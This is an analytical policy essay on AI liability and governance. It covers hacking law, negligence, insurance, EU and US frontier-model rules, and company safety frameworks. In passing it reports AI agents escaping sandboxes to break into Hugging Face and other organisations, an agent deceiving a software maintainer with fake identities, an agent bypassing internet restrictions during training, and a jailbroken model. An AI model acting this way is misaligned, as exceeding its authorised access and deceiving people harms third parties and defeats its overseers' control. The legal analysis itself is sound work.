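Any legal system has thousands of gaps, and most of them do no harm. A gap in governance is meaningful if it passes four tests:

1. The expected damage is large.
2. No other instrument, such as liability or insurance, already reduces it to a low level.
3. A workable rule would reduce it.
4. The rule would cost less than the damage it prevents.

The tests have to count only the damage that existing law doesn't prevent. Suppose a danger would cause $10 billion of expected damage a year without any law, and the threat of lawsuits prevents 60% of it, leaving $4 billion. A new rule that would prevent a quarter of the remaining damage is worth having only if it costs less than $1 billion a year, including the cost of delaying useful products. Counting the original $10 billion as the rule's benefit would overstate that benefit tenfold.

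Suppose a company sells AI agents that run supermarket freezers. Without checks, the agents' mistakes would spoil $5 million of food a year. Every supermarket knows whose agent runs its freezers, courts make the company pay for damage caused by its carelessness, and the company can easily afford to pay. A check that costs $1 million a year would prevent nearly all the damage, so the company installs it to save money. No statute mentions freezer agents, but the gap isn't meaningful, because negligence law already prevents nearly all the damage that a statute could.

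Suppose a country imposes life imprisonment on anyone who runs a model able to exploit unknown security flaws. The models are free to download, people run them on rented computers abroad, and the responsible ministry has two inspectors. The damage is almost the same as before, so the gap remains, even though a count of statutes would suggest it had closed. The gap is meaningful only if some other rule would work, perhaps a duty on the companies that rent out the computers. If no rule would work, the danger is still real, but the country would do more good by spending its money on repairing software.

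Requiring firm proof for all four tests would rule out nearly every early rule, for the reason Collingridge gave. It seems more sensible to require stronger evidence when a rule is expensive or hard to reverse. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) offers a way to judge whether liability is already sufficient. It compares liability with regulation on four points: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for all the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Companies' better knowledge of their own activities favours liability, as does cost, because courts act mainly after harm has occurred, whereas a regulator has to supervise everybody. A company's inability to pay for all the harm, or a good chance of escaping a lawsuit, favours regulation.

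### Whose intent is it when an agent breaks in?

The main American law on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. A person who orders an agent to break into a bank's computers has committed that crime with a new tool. The law is harder to apply when an agent breaks in unasked, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Bennett Moses describes how in vitro fertilisation split the legal idea of a mother, because one woman could supply the egg and another give birth. Agents split the idea of a hacker in much the same way. OpenAI's staff started the agents but the agents chose the target, so the staff may not have intended a break-in.

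Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) write in *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's note to clients, that no court has decided how to measure intent in such a case. They suggest that a prosecutor could use a provision of the CFAA that punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". A company that switches off a model's safeguards, gives it hacking tasks and leaves it any route to the internet may well be reckless. But under that provision, recklessness is enough only for the damage. The access must still be intentional, so the argument doesn't overcome the main obstacle.

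Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asks why nobody has charged OpenAI, and how its case differs from the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that escaped. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and disabled thousands of machines. He hadn't meant to disable them, but an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because the law required only that he intend the access. Morris did intend his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI put its agents in a sandbox that was supposed to keep them off the open internet. Under the law's present wording, this difference may well decide whether OpenAI is criminally liable.

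Another case that Cohen and colleagues cite has the same limitation. In 2021 a federal court allowed a CFAA claim against Porsche to proceed after a remote software update caused unintended damage to a car, but Porsche had meant to access the car. Charging a developer's staff as accomplices is also difficult because, as Just Security explains, complicity and conspiracy require deliberate participation in the crime, not just knowledge of it. And an agent that acts for a willing user may not be an intruder. On 5 August 2026 a US appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in a CFAA claim against Perplexity, an AI company whose agents had entered customers' Amazon accounts on the customers' behalf.

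California's law may be easier to apply. Its computer-crime statute covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or "causes" access to it. A separate provision, in force since January 2026, stops a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), used both in a suit against OpenAI in September (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). The suit's central claim is that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

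Even with a defence removed, LASST must still prove its own case, including that OpenAI acted knowingly. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control without proper safeguards. If LASST can prove that, the suit looks much stronger, since a company that lets a break-in continue after learning of it can hardly claim ignorance. LASST also wasn't a victim, which is a problem because the provision on autonomous AI concerns harm "to the plaintiff". *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (California Political Review, 2026) reports that LASST knows of no such attack on itself. It relies on California's unfair competition law for the right to sue, and wants an injunction, a court order forbidding OpenAI's technology to enter other people's systems without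 permission. If LASST wins, the court will have applied general law before the next harm, which seldom happens in lawsuits.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered prosecutors to give priority to hacking that uses AI, but an executive order can't change what they have to prove. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record the risk assessment behind every decision to weaken a safeguard, because that record could help defend them against a charge of recklessness. Some companies will no doubt take more care as a result, but others will only keep better records. In Britain, Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* identifies a possible gap in the Computer Misuse Act 1990, because it is unclear whether or when negligently or recklessly releasing a system that causes cyber harm is an offence. For now, computer-crime law deters people who send agents to attack, provided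 the police can reach them, but it puts much less pressure on a developer that merely fails to contain its agents.

### Fraud

Fraud law applies with little change when a person uses AI to deceive someone. A person who obtains money by using a cloned voice commits fraud, just as they would if they imitated the voice themselves. Regulators have also adapted older rules to AI. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls. It later fined a political consultant, Steve Kramer, $6 million for calls that imitated President Biden.

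Americans lose billions of dollars a year to internet crime, although almost all of that conduct is already illegal. Many offenders live in countries that won't extradite them, and victims often can't identify them. A new offence of AI fraud would be hard to enforce for the same reasons.

Fraud law is also poorly suited to an agent that deceives people without being asked to, because fraud requires somebody to intend the deception. When an agent in AISI's July tests used fake identities on a software maintainer, nobody at AISI intended to deceive him, and he lost no money.

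### Negligence

Negligence law doesn't require intent, so it is a better fit for agents that act unasked. The victim has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and thereby caused their loss. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for reasonable care, under which a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. By that standard, a developer who refuses to spend $30 million on a safeguard that would prevent $200 million of expected damage is careless.

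In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues in detail that general law of this kind suffices for AI. He says such rules depend on what people did wrong, whatever tool they used, so courts only have to work out how the rules apply to a new tool. He admits that some AI accidents will be hard to explain. A self-driving car might swerve to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, and no expert may be able to find the fault in its neural network. If the accident is of a kind that normally happens only when somebody is careless, courts can presume carelessness and leave the company to prove otherwise. Dickinson notes that this doctrine proved useful in lawsuits over the sudden acceleration of Toyota cars. Courts could go further and impose strict liability, which makes a company pay without proof of fault.

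That is a good answer for car accidents, where the victim knows what happened and which car did it. When an AI agent enters a company's network, the company may not know what happened or which agent did it. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into hadn't noticed, and the records that would prove carelessness were on Anthropic's computers. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan) calls this the disappearing defendant problem.

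Negligence law also excludes much of the loss. Many courts, like California's in the gas leak cases, refuse damages for lost business unless the victim also suffered injury or property damage, and lost business makes up much of the cost of a large cyberattack. If a criminal deliberately misuses a model, the developer can argue that the criminal caused the harm. Victims can sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but it expressly bars claims for negligent software design.

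### Product liability and the revised EU directive

Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective goods. American courts disagree about whether software counts as a product, although in 2025 a federal judge in Florida provisionally treated a chatbot app as one. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim must prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not carelessness. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, courts can also presume a defect, a link or both, if the victim shows that what they presume is likely.

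The directive helps a patient whose AI-controlled insulin pump delivers the wrong dose. It would help much less after a catastrophic cyberattack, because only individuals can claim, and it excludes property and data used only for professional purposes. A repeat of NotPetya would cost companies billions of euros, and the directive would cover almost none of that. A patient injured because the attack shut down a hospital might have a claim if a defective product caused the injury, but the hospital would not.

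The directive also gives manufacturers a defence if they never put the product on the market, so it probably doesn't cover a model that escapes from a developer's internal tests before release. It also excludes free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to help victims prove fault in AI cases under national law, which might have covered some of these losses. In 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because agreement was unlikely.

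### When the damage is bigger than the company

Even a fully successful lawsuit can't recover more than the defendant has. Suppose a firm with $100 billion in assets runs a 1% yearly chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion a year. But the firm can pay at most $100 billion, so its expected payment is at most $1 billion a year, and everyone else bears at least four-fifths of the expected damage.

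Now suppose a safeguard would halve the chance of disaster, saving society an expected $2.5 billion a year. If the firm is strictly liable, its expected payment falls from $1 billion to $500 million, so it has no financial reason to spend more than $500 million on the safeguard. It would therefore reject a safeguard that costs between $500 million and $2.5 billion, even though the benefit to society would exceed the cost.

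Negligence law does somewhat better here, because a firm that has taken reasonable care owes nothing. Suppose the safeguard costs $800 million and a court would consider it part of reasonable care. The firm would buy it to avoid $1 billion in expected damages. Under strict liability, the firm would not buy it, because the safeguard and the remaining $500 million in expected damages would total $1.3 billion, more than the $1 billion it expects to pay if it does nothing. But negligence law no longer gives the firm enough reason to buy the safeguard if it costs more than $1 billion, and it depends on a court knowing what reasonable care is. If victims sue successfully only half the time, the incentive falls by half under either rule.

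Companies do run out of money to pay for the harm they cause. The Californian electricity company PG&E had known for years that its power lines could start fires. In 2019 it filed for bankruptcy, facing an estimated $30 billion in wildfire claims. It agreed to a $13.5 billion fund for victims, half of it in its own shares, and the fund has paid people about 70% of their approved claims.

The calculation leaves out some restraints on a firm. Its managers care about their reputations, their freedom and the people they might hurt, and a disaster would destroy the firm's future profits as well as its present assets. But a start-up with little money, or a group that releases model weights for free, has much less to lose than the firm in the example.

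Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts deal with the shortfall by awarding punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophic. A firm would then pay for the risk of disaster while it still had the money. The Hugging Face break-in might be a natural case for such an award, but Hugging Face isn't suing. The US Supreme Court has also held that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual loss, and in a near miss the actual loss is small.

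### Insurance and the nuclear comparison

Compulsory insurance could fix the incentive. If the firm in the example had to insure the whole $500 billion, a fair premium would be $5 billion a year. A safeguard that halved the risk would save the firm $2.5 billion a year in premiums, which equals the benefit to society. Shavell (2005) analyses such requirements as a remedy for injurers who couldn't pay in full. The requirements work only if the insurer can see how careful the firm is. Otherwise a careless firm pays the same premium as a careful one, and may take less care than it would without insurance. Insurers can be effective inspectors, as when many responded to heavy ransomware losses around 2020 by refusing to cover companies that let staff log in remotely with only a password.

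But nobody sells $500 billion of cover. Worldwide premiums for cyber insurance were about $15 billion in 2024, so a single claim of that size would equal more than 30 years of premiums. Insurers can predict their losses when thousands of customers have unrelated accidents, but one flaw in shared software may hit all of them on the same day. Since 2023 the Lloyd's of London market has required cyber policies to exclude the most damaging attacks by states. Since January 2026 American insurers have also had standard wording they can use to exclude generative AI from general business policies. Dickinson recommends private insurance for victims who can't prove that anybody was at fault. That is reasonable for car accidents, but insurers are least willing to cover catastrophes.

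Governments met this problem in the 1950s, when private companies wanted to build nuclear power stations and couldn't insure them fully. Under the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as since amended, operators must insure each site privately for $500 million. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes up to about $158 million per reactor, whoever was at fault, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides how to handle any remaining damage. This gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety, but the cap also protects the industry from the worst losses. A fund of that size would cover about 3% of the damage in the AI example.

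A company with unlimited liability may still be unable to pay for the damage it causes. Japan makes nuclear operators liable without limit, even if they were not at fault. At the time of the Fukushima disaster in 2011, it required them to have ¥120 billion of insurance or equivalent security for each site. TEPCO, the company responsible, has since paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, over 80 times that amount. It could do so only because the state lent it the money and took control of the company.

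Both countries license and inspect nuclear plants rather than rely on liability to keep reactors safe. Liability mostly determines who pays when licensing and inspection fail. AI developers face no comparable licensing, and the new AI statutes mostly require them to publish and report information.

### Liability adapts, but it needs cases

The best defence of general law is that courts can adapt it as technology changes. In 1928 two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off the American coast because they had no working radios to receive the weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios then, and no statute required them. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway in 1932, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device. A court could likewise hold a company liable for failing to use a cheap method of monitoring its AI agents, even before a statute requires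 it.

Rules written early may lock in the wrong standard. Minnesota required licences for lift operators in its larger cities from 1901, and operators' unions liked such restrictions, which kept out competitors. Automatic lifts later made the job unnecessary. Dickinson thinks AI rules would have the same faults, because legislators can't predict the technology, large companies help write the rules that govern them, and agencies can't amend those rules quickly. He is right that we should compare real courts with real regulators, not ideal ones.

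He uses the CFAA as a warning. Congress passed it in 1986 to target sophisticated hackers, and later extended it to practically every computer connected to the internet. Some courts then read it so broadly that an employee who checked personal email at work could have broken federal law, until the Supreme Court narrowed it in 2021. The history also supports the opposite conclusion, because the CFAA was itself a special law for a new technology, and without laws like it there would be much less general law to apply to AI agents today. Britain at first relied on existing law. An appeal court quashed the forgery convictions of two men who had broken into Prestel, an early online service, because forgery law didn't fit what they had done, and the country's highest court upheld that decision in 1988. Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act two years later.

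Courts also develop the law only when somebody brings a case. Bennett Moses (2003), in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, praises judge-made law for its flexibility and sometimes prefers it to legislation, but concedes that it is slow and piecemeal. LASST's founder decided to sue because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had indicated that it wouldn't, and Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face. The appeal ruling in the Morris worm case came about 28 months after the worm's release. If the length of hacking task that AI models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, it would grow more than sixtyfold in that time.

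Liability therefore seems well suited to frequent accidents of moderate size, where victims know whom to sue and companies can learn from each case. It is badly suited to a rare disaster that would bankrupt the company responsible, because the first case may come too late. It can still help prevent catastrophes, since many of the precautions that prevent small break-ins also prevent large ones.

Legislators can combine regulation with liability. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) presents a model in which neither reduces risk by the right amount when used alone. Regulation falls short because officials know too little, and liability falls short because some injurers escape suit or can't pay. American courts generally treat obeying a safety statute as evidence, but not proof, of reasonable care. An early AI rule could therefore set a minimum and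 leave courts free to demand more as the technology changes, unless legislators bar suits against companies that comply.

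## What AI laws and company commitments now require

The European Union and California already set minimum rules for frontier models. As of December 2026, these rules mainly require developers to assess their models' risks, write down their precautions and report what they find. The European Commission can also restrict the sale of a dangerous model in the EU before the model does any damage. No American regulator has that power under an AI law now in force, so when the US government wanted to halt a frontier model in June, it used export controls. Most rules are weakest on developers' internal use of their models, even though OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into real systems during the companies' own tests.

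### The EU's duties and powers

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. They apply to any company, EU or foreign, that puts such a model on the EU market, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on sale when the duties began. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, the threshold of 10^25 training operations. Unless it can show that the model poses no systemic risk, it must also test the model (partly by attacking its safeguards), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines it runs on.

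The act doesn't specify how much testing is enough. Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice that gives more detail, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses has to show the Commission in some other way that it complies with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

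Under the safety chapter, a developer must always consider the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It decides in advance how much of each risk it will accept. It then estimates the risk from tests and other evidence, and may continue developing, selling or using the model only if the estimate is within its limits. Before release, it sends a report with its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also let independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available.

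This is the Western rule that comes closest to requiring a developer to stop before harm occurs. But the developer sets its own limits, so a company with a high tolerance for risk might never have to stop unless the AI Office objects.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Mondaq, the AI Office starts with a formal request for information, and it sent the first requests on 29 August. If the answers are insufficient, the office can conduct its own evaluation of the model, and the act lets it demand access to the source code. It can then require the company to fix the problem and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. Businesses that build on a model can prompt an inquiry by complaining to the AI Office.

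A company that breaks the rules or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, that is €1.5 billion, which could well change its plans. But the AI Office normally has to gather evidence before it can restrict a model, and that may be too slow for a fast-moving emergency.

The act's coverage of internal use is less clear. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But the duties for systemic risk apply throughout a model's life, which starts with the main training run under the Commission's guidelines, and the code calls for evaluations during development. A developer that intends to sell a model in Europe therefore has to consider its risks well before release. If the developer keeps the model entirely for its own research, the act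 probably doesn't apply. The Commission's explicit power to restrict a model also concerns its availability on the market, so it would be poorly suited to stopping an experiment in a San Francisco laboratory.

### What California requires

SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained or started to train a frontier model and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each must publish a safety framework covering ten matters listed in the enacted text, which AGORA reproduces. These include how the company decides that a model could be dangerous, what precautions it then takes, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft.

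Each company decides what to commit to in its framework, so it could comply with the law while promising very little. Once it has published the framework, however, breaking those commitments violates state law.

SB 53 has unusually direct rules on how companies use their own models internally. The framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from this use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and how it reviews its precautions before deciding to use a model extensively in-house. Every three months, the company sends a summary of any assessment of these risks to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The agency's page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a confidential portal for the summaries.

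The quarterly summaries give the state information it would otherwise lack, but SB 53 doesn't authorise the agency to reject an assessment or order changes. A company can also choose another reasonable schedule. The public can't request the summaries, because the law exempts them from California's public-records act. A developer must provide a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others, so a model that stays inside the company doesn't need one.

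Only the state's attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. A company with yearly revenue of $50 billion takes in that much in about ten minutes. The fine alone gives a large developer little reason to delay a profitable model, although several violations would add up and a lawsuit would be embarrassing.

SB 53 also requires smaller frontier developers to publish basic transparency reports, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalty clause mentions only large ones. A well-funded start-up that trained a frontier model but sold very little could apparently ignore those duties without risking the fine. The law does not authorise officials to stop a release or shut down a model, however large the developer.

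### Other states, and whether federal law overrides them

New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in 2025, prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments that brought the act into line with California's law removed this ban. The amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, still requires developers to publish frameworks. It also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

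Illinois has gone further on verification by requiring yearly independent audits from 2028. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, which would be a real improvement on taking its word. But a company that promised the wrong tests could still pass. Tam describes a narrower Connecticut law that focuses on internal channels for reporting risks and on protecting whistleblowers.

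Two California bills introduced in 2025 deal with who should check AI systems. The original version of SB 813 would have had the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained a defence against some lawsuits for injury or property damage. This would have rewarded developers for submitting to outside checks, but it would also have weakened the pressure that lawsuits put on them to prevent harm, and certifiers might have competed for customers by being lenient. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

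Congress could override the state laws, and the industry has pressed it to do so. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. Tam, writing after the White House Accord of September 2026, still advises companies to check whether the state laws apply to them.

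SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it allows California to accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard instead of its own if the federal one is roughly as strict.

### Voluntary testing in Washington

The federal government's main policy on testing frontier models is voluntary. *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (Lee, 2026) reports that Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier version on 21 May. That draft would have let developers share a model with the government for up to 90 days before release, with no licences or penalties. Trump thought even this might hinder America's lead over China.

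He signed a revised order 12 days later. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) cuts the period to 30 days. It directs officials to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities, and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that this part doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. Because the test measures hacking abilities, a model that was alarming only for its knowledge of biology might not be covered.

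Officials presented the resulting framework to leading AI companies at the White House on 4 August but didn't publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes some of its contents, based on other reports and a person familiar with the briefing. The framework reportedly excludes open-weight models and asks companies to submit models as close to launch as possible, so a developer could have been using a model internally for months before officials saw it. During the review, the company's employees would have limited access to the model. If this is accurate, the framework restricts internal use, but only late in development and for at most 30 days.

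Critics disagree about whether the arrangement is too weak or too strong. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group that campaigns for enforceable rules on advanced AI, wrote to Trump on 9 September asking him to publish the framework. It had argued that a rulebook can't protect the public if only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called the process a "de facto licensing regime". He has a point, because a government can make it hard for companies to refuse a request, as this one showed in June.

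### The order that stopped two models

Trump signed an order that ruled out mandatory licensing under its testing programme. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export-control law to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the company had to suspend all use of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic then disabled both models for its customers. The government acted because a partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic called the jailbreak simple and thought that other companies' public models had similar weaknesses.

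Two weeks later, the department let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, and it lifted the controls completely on 30 June. According to Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity. These promises resemble parts of a safety law, but they bind only one company and came from private negotiations.

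CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI, without being ordered to, delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and offered the model only to a small group of vetted partners. Altman accepted that extensive safety testing was reasonable but objected to "the government picking the customers".

The June order shows that the United States can use export controls to stop a frontier model quickly, and that such an order can apply even to staff inside the company. Washington therefore has some power to restrain a developer, but export controls are poorly suited to the job. They exist to keep technology from foreigners, so an American employee running a dangerous experiment in the United States may not need a licence. They are also of little use once a developer has published a model's weights. Risk assessments like those under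 SB 53 play no formal part in the decision, so a developer can't easily predict what would lead the government to issue an order or lift it.

### The White House Accord and what followed

Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and after release, including whether they hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor should check it independently, and a committee of the company's board should oversee everyone involved and make sure problems get fixed.

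Monitoring during training covers much of the internal use that other rules miss. However, the accord is voluntary, and none of the four layers lets an official halt anything. The accord leaves open whether these steps could become law "over time".

The accord may still have some legal effect. Arnold & Porter point out that a signatory that breaks its public promises could face a claim for deceptive practices or, if it is a listed company that has misled investors, action by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Courts might also use the accord to decide what counts as reasonable care, even for companies that didn't sign it. That would give judges in negligence cases a more specific standard for AI developers than they have now.

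On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists the other leaders as Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

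El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* finds nothing in the announcement that gives the group a role in enforcing the accord, and notes that Trump had ruled out federal AI regulation. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that the group has 120 days to study the risks and recommend what the government should do, so its recommendations should arrive around the beginning of February 2027. It is also due to look at how companies report AI-related hacks and whether existing federal powers could improve the response.

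The accord had no firm timetable until 3 December, when the force met the companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the dates that came out of the meeting. The companies agreed that by 31 December they would form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a process for putting controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance.

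These dates make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its word. But the board committees could end up reviewing compliance with standards their companies had adopted the same week. A company that missed the date could also point to the words "will aim" and say it had tried. No binding federal rule on frontier model safety had followed the accord by the time of the meeting.

### Britain tests by invitation

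AISI has learned more about frontier models' hacking skills than most regulators, but it has no legal power to demand a model, delay a release or impose a fine. Developers let it test their models because they want the results, or because refusing would look bad. Anthropic showed how easily this arrangement can change with its decision on Claude Mythos 5.1, which it launched on 1 September for approved partners only.

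ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to give AISI access before release, though it gave access to similar American organisations. British officials reportedly saw a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. Anthropic hadn't explained its decision when the article appeared. AISI had recently published its account of Mythos 5 deceiving real people, and American export controls had barred foreigners from using that model in June. Either might have contributed to the decision, but there is no public evidence that it did.

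The British government replied that it still worked closely with Anthropic, and that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release only a week earlier. That is good evidence that voluntary testing can work when a developer cooperates. But a developer with a worrying model has the most to lose from an outside test and is free to refuse one.

### China checks models before release, mostly for content

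China's rules are binding and apply before release. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a company to complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities if it offers the Chinese public a service that can influence opinion. In practice, the company needs the Cyberspace Administration's acceptance before a full public launch. Officials can order a company to correct problems or suspend its service, and can penalize it under China's cybersecurity and data laws.

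The assessment mainly covers different dangers than the American laws do. A technical document that Chinese companies began using in 2024 lists 31 risks, mostly concerning political content, discrimination, business misconduct and violations of people's rights. Under this document, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. A model that is very good at breaking into computer networks could presumably still pass. China's national standards body has also published a safety framework that discusses weapons and loss of control, but it is voluntary.

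The 2023 measures also exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they don't cover internal use. They probably don't cover a company that only publishes weights for people abroad to download, either. Chinese law therefore gives officials strong power to keep a model from Chinese consumers, but it does little about the open-weight models that worry Western security agencies.

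### How company frameworks are supposed to work

Company frameworks start from a list of dangerous abilities. The developer decides what level of each ability would require stronger precautions, tests its models as they improve, and adds the precautions when a model reaches that level or the developer can't rule out that it has. This is meant to avoid burdening harmless models while preparing for dangerous ones before they exist.

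Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified such safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses, particularly of models that could speed up AI research. Some companies have therefore promised to control internal use more strictly than any law outside California requires.

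A company that writes such a framework also runs the tests, judges the results and can change the text. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change publicly. The clause is understandable, since one company's restraint may achieve little if everyone switches to a less careful rival, but it also lets the least careful developer weaken the others' promises.

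### When companies have stopped

OpenAI stopped work several times in 2026 without a government order. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that on 7 August the company paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. Its framework required roughly this for a model that might be Critical. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had also paused some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

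In September, one of OpenAI's agents got around restrictions on internet access during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models. A few days later, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

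The decision on GPT-6.1 is the best evidence that a company's own precautions can bind it. OpenAI gave up a planned product because of its own tests, before the model had harmed any customer. The earlier pauses are somewhat weaker evidence, since they came after the break-in at Hugging Face was public and OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny. None of the stops seems to have set the company back much. By early December it was selling GPT-6.2 Astra, which also has the Critical rating. No law required OpenAI to get an outsider to agree that the problem was fixed before it resumed work.

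### When a promise to stop disappeared

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies instead on published plans for improving safety and regular reports on risk.

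Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may become less safe. That may be true, but this collective-action problem is also why people doubt voluntary restraint, and a company in a close race can almost always argue that it has no significant lead. A promise to pause matters most when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, and Anthropic's promise no longer covers those circumstances.

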